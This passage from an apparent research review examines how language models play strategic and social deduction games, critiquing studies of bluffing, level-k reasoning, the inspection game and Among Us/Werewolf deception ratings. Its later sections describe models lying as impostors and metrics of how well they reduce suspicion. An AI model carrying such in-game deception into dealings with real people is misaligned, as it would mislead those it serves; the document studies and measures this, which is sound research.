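In February 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. Five gave enough usable answers in this game. The table shows how often each bluffed when its number was 3 or lower. The equilibrium player bluffs two thirds of the time with those numbers. The last two columns compare predictions of these choices in games held back for testing, based on either the model's own bluff rate in other games or the equilibrium rate. Each figure is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the model's actual choices, calculated from the published fits.

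| Model | Bluff rate | Predicting from its own rate | Predicting from the equilibrium rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.2% | 54% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.1% | 54% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63.0% | 52% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.1% | 55% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.9% | 70% | 36% |

A fixed tendency to bluff predicted each model's choices about as well as the equilibrium rate or better. The equilibrium rate predicted about as well only for the three models that happened to bluff about that often, and even they did not bluff with the same numbers as an equilibrium player. The equilibrium player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3, while Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3.

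These results count against the idea that the models had worked out the equilibrium. They are weaker evidence about whether the models were paying attention to their opponents' behaviour. The only rival prediction based on the opponent's past thresholds used a payoff formula from an incorrect description of the game, so its poor performance means little.

The tendency also depends on the wording of the instructions. With the original wording, GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 7.9% of its chances when playing a copy of itself. With two plainer descriptions of the same payoffs, it bluffed in 67.4% and 65.0%. Claude Haiku's rate stayed between 57% and 59% with all three wordings. Only the original wording used the word "bluff", which may have made GPT-4o-mini bluff less, but the plainer versions also reminded the model each round which claims it could make. Either way, 10.9% is a poor estimate of how often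 GPT-4o-mini would bluff in general, and an even poorer one of how well it could bluff.

### Silent models that looked strategic

These are corrected figures. Pechon-Elkins and Chun published an earlier version of the study, then checked it against the raw transcripts and withdrew most of its main findings.

Strategic Claim was one of four games. Another was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Text-Dixit, a storyteller gives a clue to one of six surreal scenes and predicts how confident the guesser will be. In Say the Same Thing, two players start with different words and keep choosing new ones until they match. An auction served as a control that required strategy but gave players no information about each other.

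Most of the damage came from a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Reasoning models often reached the limit before answering, and the software replaced the missing answer with a fixed move without reporting an error. In Strategic Claim, this move was an honest-looking claim of 1. It accounted for 1,274 of Kimi K2 Thinking's 1,280 moves and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's.

| Finding in the first version | What the transcripts showed |
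|---|---|
| Bluffing settled close to an equilibrium rate of 34% | The right figure was 67%. The models' real rate in the last two rounds was 51.5%, and the substituted moves had pulled it down to 34.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking timed its defections strategically | 78% of its answers were empty, and the software recorded each as a defection |
| Rewording the instructions eliminated bluffing | The analysis had counted missing data as zero |
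| Models that read partners well bluffed badly (a correlation of −0.95) | Only four models had enough valid data for both games, and their correlation could be anything from −0.96 to 0.85 |

The 34% target came from a version of the game with different payoffs from the one the models played. It is close to the correct equilibrium's overall bluff rate of one third, which includes players with high numbers, who never bluff. But the study measured the bluff rate only among players with low numbers. The apparently precise match with the theory therefore resulted from two unrelated mistakes.

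In the auction, the bid substituted for a missing answer was half the player's valuation. That is the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer appeared to bid perfectly. Substitutes made up 88.8% of Kimi K2 Thinking's bids. The errors also raised the ratings of models that had answered properly, because they got credit for beating opponents that hadn't.

In Say the Same Thing, more than a third of the recorded moves were fragments of cut-off answers. Players matched in 99.6% of the 264 games without such fragments, and in 63% they matched in the first round. At least half of these games must have been between different models, so a habit of one particular model cannot explain the result. But both players always received the same score and nearly every pair succeeded, so the game could not be used to rank the models.

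### Opponents that reason to a known depth

Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that testing whether a model responds to its opponent would require scripted partners. If researchers program the opponent, they know how it chooses its moves and what the best reply is. They usually use level-k players. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without considering anyone else, and a player at each higher level best responds to the level below.

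Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that in many games, an observer cannot tell these levels apart. Suppose two players each claim a share of five apples and get nothing if their claims total more than five. If a level-0 player claims two, a level-1 player claims the other three, and a level-2 player claims two, so an observer cannot tell the level-2 player from the level-0 player.

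Zhang and Sarkar therefore built games in which each level makes a different choice. In one, each player picks a number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points, plus 24 if the number is 2 below the opponent's, or 8 if it is 1 below. Level 0 picks 70, level 1 picks 68, level 2 picks 66, and so on down to 50 for level 10. Because a player could follow this sequence by subtracting 2 each time, they added a five-player game in which the sequence runs 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on.

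They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning where available, and published the results in August 2026. In one condition, the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, they gave the model 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random variation. The table shows the range across the four models for how often each played exactly one level above its opponent.

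| Game | Opponent's depth described | Opponent's past moves shown |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing 20 points | 49–88% | 1–3% |

Sonnet always has the lowest figure in the middle column. Against deeper opponents it consistently stopped one level too early, although it calculated each step correctly. The other models mostly managed up to ten levels, far more than people do. But a model that knows its opponent's level only has to repeat a calculation the right number of times, without discovering anything about the opponent.

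Zhang and Sarkar interpret the last column as a failure to infer the opponent's depth from its play, but their scoring rule makes this doubtful. In the game, two players divide 20 points, and both receive their claims if the total is 20 or less. Otherwise, the lower claimant gets 80% of their claim and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent aims for 19, so the scoring rule treats 18 as the correct reply. The formula that generated the moves implies that even the least random of these opponents claimed 19 only 41% of the time and usually claimed less. Against that opponent, claiming 18 earns an average of 5.9 points, while claiming 15 earns 10.5. A model that responded sensibly to the opponent's actual moves would therefore have scored zero for accuracy.

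The same problem arises with the deepest-reasoning opponent in the number game. The expected reply was 50, but the models picked 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back on the level-0 choice. However, picking 70 guaranteed 70 points, while picking 50 would have averaged about 68 because the opponent did not always play its intended number.

High accuracy is also ambiguous. In the rest of the number game, the opponent's moves cluster tightly, so a model can find the most common move and subtract 2 without representing the opponent's reasons for choosing it.

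### Working and shirking

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compare a player's whole sequence of choices with several rules for learning about an opponent, rather than checking each move against a correct answer. They collected the language-model data between August and October 2025.

The main game is the inspection game. In each of 150 rounds, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 points for working when the employer inspects or shirking when the employer does not, and nothing otherwise. The tested player is always the employee. The employer is a program that tracks the employee's choices and also accounts for how its own choices affect them.

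Let $p$ be the employee's estimate of the chance that the employer will not inspect. The advantage of working over shirking is then

$$50(1-p)-50p=50-100p.$$

Three learning rules differ in what the player updates after each round:

- **Reward learning** ignores the employer and tracks how well each action has paid. If $V$ is the value of the chosen action and $R$ is the reward, then $V\leftarrow V+\eta(R-V)$.
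- **Fictitious play** tracks the employer's choices. If $N$ is 1 when the employer did not inspect and 0 when it did, then $p\leftarrow p+\eta(N-p)$.
- **Influence play** also tracks the effect of the player's own choices on the employer. If $W$ is 1 when the employee worked and 0 when it shirked, and $w$ is how likely the employee thinks the employer considered work to be, then $p\leftarrow p+\eta(N-p)+\kappa(W-w)$.

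The weights $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set how quickly the player learns. *The social brain* credits the influence rule to Hampton and colleagues, who found that it explained people's play in this game better than the two simpler rules.

Suppose both weights are 0.3, $p$ is 0.5, and the model of the employer therefore gives $w=0.2$. The employee works, and the employer inspects. If a success counts as 1 and working had a value of 0.5, a reward learner raises that value to 0.65 and becomes more likely to work again. A fictitious player lowers $p$ to 0.5 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.35, which gives working an advantage of 15 points, so it also works again. An influence player makes the same update but then adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24, which brings $p$ to 0.59 and gives shirking an advantage of 9 points, because it expects the employer to inspect less after seeing more work than the employer had expected.

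An influence player therefore tends to alternate. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game to study people with brain injuries and treats alternation as a marker of theory of mind.

Sohail and colleagues tested 67 people and about 50 to 100 copies of each language model. Three models also played with a prompt that made them predict the employer's choice before choosing their own. The researchers found which rule best predicted each group's choices and compared it with a baseline that works at a fixed rate and learns nothing. They also ran the best-predicting rule as a player to see whether it worked, switched and earned about as much as the real group had. The last column shows how many of these three measures it reproduced.

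| Player | Share of possible points | Best-fitting rule | Measures reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 55.6% | Influence play | 3 of 3 |
| People | 54.5% | Influence play | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 53.3% | Influence play | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 50.2% | Fictitious play | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 44.8% | Influence play | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1% | Reward learning | 0 of 3 |
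| DeepSeek | 35.9% | Reward learning | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | No learning rule won | Not tested |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with the extra prompt did about as well as people. But an employee who tosses a coin each round earns 50% whatever the employer does. The best group earned less than six percentage points more than that, and three groups would have earned far more by tossing a coin. In this game, then, an employee gains little more from sophisticated reasoning about the employer than from being unpredictable. It is hard to gain much more, because the employer adapts too.

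The extra prompt raised every model's score, and Sohail and colleagues conclude that it induced more sophisticated reasoning. That may be true, but the prompt asks the player to predict what the employer will do and then choose the best reply, as in fictitious play. Any player that followed these instructions would tend to fit rules of this kind more closely, which partly explains the closer fit. Gemini's results also show why the names of the rules should not be taken too literally. Influence play, the most sophisticated of the three rules, fitted Gemini best when Gemini predicted first, although those predictions were worse than chance.

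### Rock-paper-scissors against three opponents

Sohail and colleagues' second game tests whether a player can adjust to opponents of different depths. It comes from Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, a study of human brain activity. The opponent is a program that reasons at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds. Its reasoning starts from the assumption that a player who isn't thinking ahead will repeat recent favourites. If both players have lately favoured rock, the three opponents do this:

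| Opponent | What it assumes | Its move | Winning reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Nothing about the other player, so it repeats its own favourite | Rock | Paper |
| Level 1 | The other player will repeat rock | Paper | Scissors |
| Level 2 | The other player expects rock from it, and will play paper | Scissors | Rock |

The language models saw the letters J, Q and Z instead of the usual names, to avoid habits learned from ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

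GPT-5 outscored the people and both versions of DeepSeek against every opponent. It was also the only player that improved as the opponents became more sophisticated, gaining 0.057 points a round with each extra level. With each level, people's scores fell by 0.032 points a round and DeepSeek's fell by 0.233, or by 0.116 when it predicted first.

The researchers used CHASE, a model by Buergi and colleagues, to estimate from a player's moves how likely the player thought each opponent level was. By this measure, GPT-5 usually played one level above its opponent, as it should, in all three cases, while people clearly did so only against level 0.

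The comparison favours GPT-5 in several ways. GPT-5 could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, whereas people had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. People also played the three opponents in turn and had to adjust to each, while each copy of GPT-5 played only one. The researchers combined the records of three copies into one "participant" for the modelling.

The people in Sohail and colleagues' study were also relatively weak players. In Buergi and colleagues' experiments, people scored above chance against all three opponents, and CHASE classified 79% of them as reasoning deeply enough to outthink a level-2 opponent. In Sohail and colleagues' sample, the share was 43% (80 of 184). GPT-5's share of 93% (174 of 188) is higher than both, but its lead is much smaller over the people in Buergi and colleagues' experiments.

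### What the best-fitting rule leaves open

A comparison like this shows which of the tested rules predicts best, but all of them may be wrong. For example, reward learning fitted DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 better than it fitted the other language models. Yet without the extra prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds, while reward learning, run as a player with DeepSeek's fitted settings, worked in 66.2%. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 4.8% and 59.1%. Both models shirked nearly every time, which can be explained without any rule about learning from rewards.

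GPT-5's result is better but incomplete. The influence rule reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and how much it earned, but the rule switched in 42.6% of rounds and GPT-5 in 53.1%. Switching is the behaviour meant to reveal influence play, so something else probably contributed to GPT-5's choices.

Small differences can also decide which model is preferred. Hsieh and colleagues compared similar rules on 122 people using a score in which lower is better. Influence play averaged 306.3 and reward learning 307.4. Added up over the whole group, that 1.1-point gap clearly favours influence play, but a gap of that size is usually too small to choose between two models for any one person.

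In rock-paper-scissors, the model that best fitted a player did not indicate how well the player adapted. CHASE, which describes a player who adapts to the opponent's depth of reasoning, fitted DeepSeek best, although DeepSeek failed to adapt to a level-2 opponent. A related model fitted GPT-5 better once the researchers penalised CHASE for its extra complexity, but they still used CHASE to infer GPT-5's beliefs. That analysis excluded nearly half of all trials because CHASE gave no belief a probability above 50%. Players whose inferred beliefs were more often right did not score reliably higher. This correlation would be hard to detect among copies of GPT-5 because they play so similarly, but it was not reliable among people either.

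The game also has a shortcut, because the winning replies in the table above depend only on the two players' recent favourite moves. Against level 0, the winning reply is the move that beats the opponent's favourite. Against level 1, it is the move that the player's own favourite beats, and against level 2, it is the opponent's favourite. A program could keep a tally of each player's recent moves, try all three rules and stay with the one that is winning.

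A small change would turn the game into a belief-critical task. Suppose the agent has favoured rock, but the level-1 opponent has seen a false record in which it favoured scissors. The agent knows the opponent has seen this record. The opponent will now play rock instead of paper, so the agent should play paper instead of scissors. Only the opponent's belief has changed, so a rule based on the real tallies would still choose scissors and lose.

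Another check is to vary the cover story. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, had people play against programs that modelled their opponents' reasoning. People who thought they were playing each other beat the sophisticated programs, while those who thought they were gambling in a casino lost to them. The programs were the same under both cover stories, so the difference must have come from how people approached them. Sohail and colleagues made no such comparison for language models in their games.

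Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used an automated search to write and test programs that predicted each player's moves, rather than choosing the candidate rules by hand. The human data, published by Brockbank and Vul in 2024, came from 411 people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programmed opponents. Four language models from 2025 played the same opponents. For every player, the search found a program that predicted better than a standard model from behavioural economics, which shows how much can be missing from a researcher's list of rules.

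GPT 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash won more often than people against opponents with fixed patterns, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. The simplest programs that predicted the players' moves well explain this without nested beliefs. The program for people counts how often the opponent makes each move. The programs for the two Gemini models count which move follows which, and the one for GPT 5.1 keeps a still more detailed count. Wang and colleagues rightly describe the language models' programs as more sophisticated models of the opponent. All of these programs model only the opponent's habits, and include no reasoning by the opponent about the player.

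That assumption fails against opponents that learn and exploit the player's patterns, and both people and language models generally did worse against these opponents. GPT-5's success against Sohail and colleagues' level-1 and level-2 programs seems to conflict with this, but those programs base their play on the moves a player has recently favoured. Wang and colleagues' adaptive opponents look for patterns in the order of moves, which are harder for a player to notice in its own play.

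## Do winners of social deduction games win by deceiving?

In a social deduction game, a few players secretly work against the rest, and everyone spends much of the game discussing who they might be. These games appeal to researchers who want to study deception and its detection together. The researchers usually rank models by win rate, which assumes that the winners were better at deceiving or at detecting deception.

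### Games with a hidden minority

In Mafia, also called Werewolf, the werewolves know each other, but ordinary villagers know only their own role. Each night the werewolves kill someone. Each day the survivors talk and then vote to remove a player. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once there are as many werewolves as villagers.

In Avalon, all players stay in the game and choose teams for a series of missions, which members of the evil side can secretly sabotage. One player on the good side, Merlin, knows who most of the evil players are. If the good side completes three missions, the evil side can still win by identifying Merlin. Merlin therefore has to guide teammates without being obvious, much as Alice has to help Bob without helping Eve in Decrypto.

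In Among Us, crewmates on a spaceship win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. The impostors pretend to do tasks, kill crewmates when nobody is looking, and win if there are as many of them as crewmates or if time runs out.

These games seem to require players on both sides to model what others believe. Suppose an impostor has killed someone in the reactor room. If Ana saw the impostor leave, the impostor may do best to admit having been there and claim that the victim was still alive. If nobody saw, claiming to have been somewhere else is safer. Which story will work depends on what Ana believes. Ana, in turn, has to consider why each player says what they do.

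However, the majority's side of the game is less demanding than it looks. A player's role is fixed, and a crewmate can often infer it from physical evidence, such as who was near the body, without considering what anyone believes.

### Ways to win without deceiving anyone

Luck alone wins many games. Take a version of Werewolf with one werewolf and four villagers that begins with a vote. If votes remove a player at random, the first catches the werewolf one time in five. Otherwise the werewolf kills someone, leaving three players, and the second vote has a one-in-three chance. The villagers therefore win

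$$\frac{1}{5}+\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{7}{15}\approx 47\%$$

of games, and the werewolf wins the other 53% without having to say anything.

An impostor can also win by hiding until time runs out, or because the crewmates make mistakes. Stock phrases help too, since a model has probably read many denials and accusations and can produce similar ones without considering its listeners. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between language-model agents. Impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. They equivocated more under social pressure, but this rarely improved their chances of winning.

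Voters can also take a shortcut by removing whoever sounds most suspicious. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, who wins by being voted out. A player who sounds guilty may be doing so on purpose, so voters have to consider what that player wants them to believe.

Win rates cannot distinguish these ways of winning. *Beyond Survival* (2025) criticises survival time as a measure for similar reasons. It instead uses more than 100 hours of video of Werewolf games to compare models' statements and votes with the winning side's strategies. This describes play in much more detail, but it treats the winners' strategies as correct, and a side can win despite a poor strategy.

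The problem affects conclusions about safety. In *Among Us* (NeurIPS 2025), Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested 18 models and introduced a rating called Deception Elo. They suggested that frontier models win more because they are better at deceiving, not at detecting deception. To check a claim like this, researchers need to know what the other players believed.

### Asking players whom they suspect

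Mirakhor, whose 2026 thesis also includes the Hanabi results described earlier, built a version of Among Us called AmongUs-X that does this through belief elicitation. Belief elicitation means asking an agent during play to state its beliefs, usually as probabilities. Each game has five to seven players, including one or two impostors, and each player sees only what happens in its own room. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, everyone speaks three times and then votes.

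Each player states the probability that each of the others is an impostor, just before the discussion and again just before the vote. For the 11 open-weight models, Mirakhor also asked "Is this player the impostor?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. This helps because an impostor may state false beliefs to maintain its cover story.

The main measure of deception is the average fall in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor over a meeting. If $b_j(i)$ is the probability that crewmate $j$ gives to player $i$ being an impostor, and $O_i$ is the set of living crewmates with recorded beliefs, then

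$$\Delta S_i=\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{j\in O_i}\left(b_j^{\text{before}}(i)-b_j^{\text{after}}(i)\right).$$

Suppose three crewmates put the chance that Eve is an impostor at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 before a meeting, and at 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 after it. Eve's score is the average drop, (0.20 + 0.05 − 0.10) / 3 = 0.05. A positive score means that suspicion of her fell on average, although the third crewmate came to suspect her more.

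Mirakhor calculated seven other measures:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Detection | How close a player's suspicions are to the truth |
| Social influence | How much the other players' voting intentions change over a meeting |
| Belief volatility | How much a player's own suspicions change over a meeting |
| Consensus | Whether a team's members intend to vote for the same player |
| Alibi grounding | How far the rooms a player claims to have visited match the rooms it did visit |
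| Coordination | Whether teammates spread out across the map and tell overlapping stories |
| Viability | Whether a player both survives and makes progress with its tasks or kills |

The name "social influence" is too strong for what this metric measures. The formula excludes the player's own vote but does not isolate the effect of what that player said, so a silent player can score nearly as high as the one who changed everybody's mind.

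### What the ratings tracked

Mirakhor ran 8,718 games. In 1,920 of them, one of 21 models played both the crewmates and the impostors. In the other 6,798, one model played all the crewmates and another played all the impostors. The strongest models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.4 was too expensive to include in the games between different models.

He then rated each of the 20 remaining models separately in the two roles and checked which skills correlated with a high rating. A correlation of 1 means the rating rises in a straight line with the skill, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

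| Rating method | Crewmate rating and detection | Impostor rating and deception | Impostor rating and viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on win rate | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Models that won as crewmates were generally good at identifying impostors and tended to vote together (a correlation of 0.83). Models that won as impostors were hardly better than others at reducing suspicion of themselves. Mirakhor concludes that ratings based on wins measure detection but not deception. The role a model played mattered more than either skill. In 26 of 37 pairs of models, the crewmates won more often regardless of which model played them.

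The contrast between the correlations of 0.81 and 0.22 is less secure than it looks. Each model played only a few of the others, so the strength of its opponents matters. The 0.81 correlation falls by nearly half when the models are rated with Bradley–Terry or TrueSkill, which adjust for opponent strength.

Twenty models are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, an observed value of 0.22 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.60. Mirakhor's narrower range, −0.10 to 0.42, comes from resampling games and meetings from the same 20 models, so it doesn't account for how the correlation might differ with other models.

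Viability does not clearly explain impostors' success better than deception does. In the two kinds of game with one impostor, deception correlated with the win-based rating at 0.36 and 0.48, and viability at 0.35 and 0.40. Viability correlated more strongly than deception only in the games with two impostors. Viability also counts kills, and impostors can win by killing enough crewmates, so some correlation with winning is almost guaranteed.

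Mirakhor's warning about ratings still holds despite these objections. A high impostor rating is poor evidence of an ability to deceive, even if deception contributes more to winning than the correlation of 0.22 suggests.

### Did any model make itself less suspected?

On average, no model won by deceiving. When models played copies of themselves, all 21 left meetings under more suspicion than when they entered. The table shows six of the 21 models.

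| Model | Games won by its impostors | Crewmates' detection score | Change in deception score per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.3% | 0.857 | −0.112 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.8% | 0.854 | −0.167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.0% | 0.836 | −0.156 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.0% | 0.777 | −0.005 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.7% | 0.824 | −0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0% | 0.761 | −0.023 |

Mirakhor interprets the pattern as a trade-off, in which models that are good at detecting impostors are bad at being impostors. But each model played against copies of itself, so Gemma's impostors had to fool Gemma's crewmates, who were good detectives, while Llama's had to fool much weaker ones. The same pattern would appear if every model were equally good at deceiving.

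He also writes that impostors won without ever deceiving anyone by this measure, which goes too far because suspicion must have fallen in some meetings. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged −0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.150. If suspicion had never fallen, the standard deviation could have been at most about 0.07 with an average that close to zero.

A larger problem is that the score has no baseline. Discussion lets crewmates combine what they saw, so suspicion of an impostor should rise even if the impostor handles the meeting well. Suppose average suspicion of Eve starts at 0.4, and a witness's testimony would raise it to 0.9 if she said nothing, but her denial limits it to 0.6. Her score is −0.2, although she lowered suspicion by 0.3 compared with staying silent. Researchers could estimate this effect by replaying the same meeting with a silent impostor.

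The score also omits anything an impostor does before the meeting. *Lies We Can See* (2026) argues that text-only games exclude much of deception, which can work through movement, position and what others see. An impostor that has convincingly faked a task may arrive at the meeting unsuspected. There is then almost no suspicion to remove, so its score for the meeting can hardly be positive.

The software may also have made lying harder. It checks players' claims about where they were against the game's records, and can add "LIE DETECTED" to the listeners' prompts. Mirakhor intended this to spare models some bookkeeping, but if listeners see the flag for lies they could not have caught themselves, the crewmates have an unfair advantage. The software also helps the impostors by choosing an alibi for them, offering three possible lies, and rejecting statements that give them away. A model playing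 an impostor therefore has to choose and defend a lie, but does not have to invent one.

### How reliable are the stated beliefs?

A player's stated beliefs are well calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true. Mirakhor measured the average gap between the probabilities crewmates gave that other players were impostors and how often those players were impostors. In games between different models, the gap was only 0.009, or 0.012 when he used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead. He concludes that the stated beliefs are faithful.

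The data behind these figures look wrong. Only 2–6% of the predictions are about impostors, but in games this small, at least a fifth of the other living players should be impostors. Llama 3.1 8B made about 78 predictions per game against copies of itself and, going by the published counts, about 900 against other models. In both cases, only about 20 per game were about impostors, so nearly all the extra predictions must have been about non-impostors. When so few predictions are about impostors, a player that always answered "0%" would have a gap of only about 0.02.

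In self-play, impostors make up a plausible 27–31% of each model's predictions, and the gaps are much larger, at 0.106 for stated probabilities and 0.273 for the other method. Mirakhor blames small samples, but these figures combine tens of thousands of predictions. The two methods agreed only loosely on individual players (correlation 0.34). His main correlations barely changed when he switched methods, so this probably does not undermine the comparison between ratings and skills, but it does mean a stated suspicion of 70% should not be taken literally.

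Mirakhor also describes detection as "solved", which the scores do not support. The detection score is 1 minus the average squared difference between a player's suspicions and the truth. A crewmate who knew only the number of impostors and suspected everyone equally would get the scores in the second column at the start of the game.

| Game | Suspecting everyone equally | Average of the 21 models | Games won by crewmates |
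|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.81 | 0.87 | 93.5% |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.84 | 0.88 | 92.3% |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.76 | 0.75 | 45.6% |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.78 | 0.78 | 65.2% |

With two impostors, the models' stated suspicions scored no better on average than suspecting everyone equally. The suspicions may still have contained useful information, because the score heavily penalises confident mistakes and the models tended to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. A model could score badly even if it often ranked the right player first.

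Asking models for their beliefs can also change how they play. In the inspection game, models played better when researchers made them predict the employer's choice first. Asking crewmates to put numbers on their suspicions just before a vote could help them in the same way. Researchers could test this by also running games without the questions.

### Invalid moves in Secret Mafia

A model also has to follow the rules, and failures to do so can distort a ranking. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition held for NeurIPS 2025, unrelated to the persuasion game of the same name. It attracted 944 agents from 76 teams, who played 29,571 games in all. There were four kinds of game:

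- **Colonel Blotto.** Two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it.
- **Iterated prisoner's dilemma.** Three players talk, then privately choose to cooperate or defect, over several rounds.
- **Codenames.** In each of two teams, one player gives one-word clues to help a teammate pick the right words from a board.
- **Secret Mafia.** Six players take part in a version of Mafia that can include a doctor and a detective.

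The organisers found that Secret Mafia rankings could reflect an agent's ability to survive other players' errors as much as its strategy. A few agents made a disproportionate share of the errors, and because of the rules for invalid moves and forfeits, these errors affected everyone else's results.

Counting forfeits as wins and losses can reverse a ranking, as a made-up example shows. Suppose opponents' invalid moves end 30% of games and count as wins for the tested agent. Agent A never makes an invalid move and wins half of the games that finish properly, so it wins 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65% overall. Agent B is the better player and wins 60% of the games that finish properly, but it forfeits 20% of all its games through its own invalid moves. It wins 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 60% overall and ranks below A.

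This problem is more common in games with more players. If each player has a 5% chance of making an invalid move during a game, errors affect about 10% of two-player games and 26% of six-player games. The organisers found the rankings for Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma relatively easy to interpret, but the Codenames rankings reflected both strategy and the ability to obey restrictions on clues.

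To reduce the effect of errors, the competition's organisers have since released a fixed set of highly ranked, low-error agents for testing new entrants. A ranking less affected by errors is not necessarily a better test of theory of mind. An agent may win at Colonel Blotto by randomising well or by counting the opponent's past moves, as in the games in the previous section. The most successful agents in the competition also relied repeatedly on structure that their designers had built around the model.

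### Giving Werewolf players a set of beliefs

If players lose because they don't keep track of who might be a werewolf, a program could keep track for them. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in a nine-player game with three werewolves. The program uses events such as votes and claims to estimate how likely each player is to have each role, and the agents see these estimates before they act.

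The results initially seem to support the idea. Across 200 matched pairs of games, the good side won 20.5% without the estimates and 39.0% with them. The published test statistic implies that the good side won only with the estimates in about 58 pairs and only without them in about 21. The witch, a good player who can poison one person, also made fewer irreversible mistakes with the estimates.

But Gao and colleagues found two reasons to doubt that the beliefs themselves were responsible. Agents acted in line with the estimates only about 21% of the time. The good side also benefited more when only the werewolves received the estimates than when only the good players did, which is the opposite of what should happen if accurate beliefs help whoever holds them.

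The werewolves already know who their teammates are, so perhaps the estimates mostly distracted them. Agents in the comparison games may also have been at a disadvantage, because their prompts kept the structure designed around beliefs but left out the beliefs. Gao and colleagues do not identify the cause. Giving agents shuffled estimates, much as BEDA's keeper was given random estimates as a control, would show how much of the benefit depends on the estimates' accuracy.

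Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, divide the work similarly in Avalon. They found that the largest reasoning models played well but needed a lot of computation for each decision, and that smaller models distilled from them did much worse. Their own agent leaves the inference about beliefs to a separate probabilistic model and uses a language model for the conversation. This is a sensible way to build a player, but a win by such an agent is not evidence that the language model inferred anything about the other players.

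### Open conversation or controlled games?

The best argument for social deduction games is that small games leave out much of what makes deception worrying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso point out that earlier studies usually checked whether a model made one false statement or chose a deceptive option. In Among Us, an agent has to lie when it suits a longer plan, stay consistent afterwards, and respond to questions it could not foresee.

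Recent play also looks more sophisticated than the AmongUs-X scores suggest. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had AI models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf in which players have special powers. In November 2026, he reported that evil teams coordinated elaborate schemes with improvised bluffs, and that good teams reasoned together to expose them. He also saw limits in the models' long-term strategy.

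These observations are newer than Mirakhor's results and suggest that models may no longer win only by surviving. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind, because an impressive bluff may not have changed anyone's mind, and the good team might have accused the wrong player anyway. Adding Mirakhor's questions about beliefs to Patel's game would help show whether bluffs change what other players believe.

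*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored 11 models separately on their actions, their stated reasoning and their messages. At the hardest of four levels, which includes games with hidden roles, GPT-5 Pro scored 82.2 for actions, 92.0 for reasoning and only 66.8 for communication. GPT-5.1 scored 86.2, 85.8 and 83.7 on the same three measures. Good stated reasoning therefore did not guarantee useful messages. However, Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the reasoning scores and was also one of the models tested, and a judge may reward a thorough explanation whether or not it guided the player's choice.

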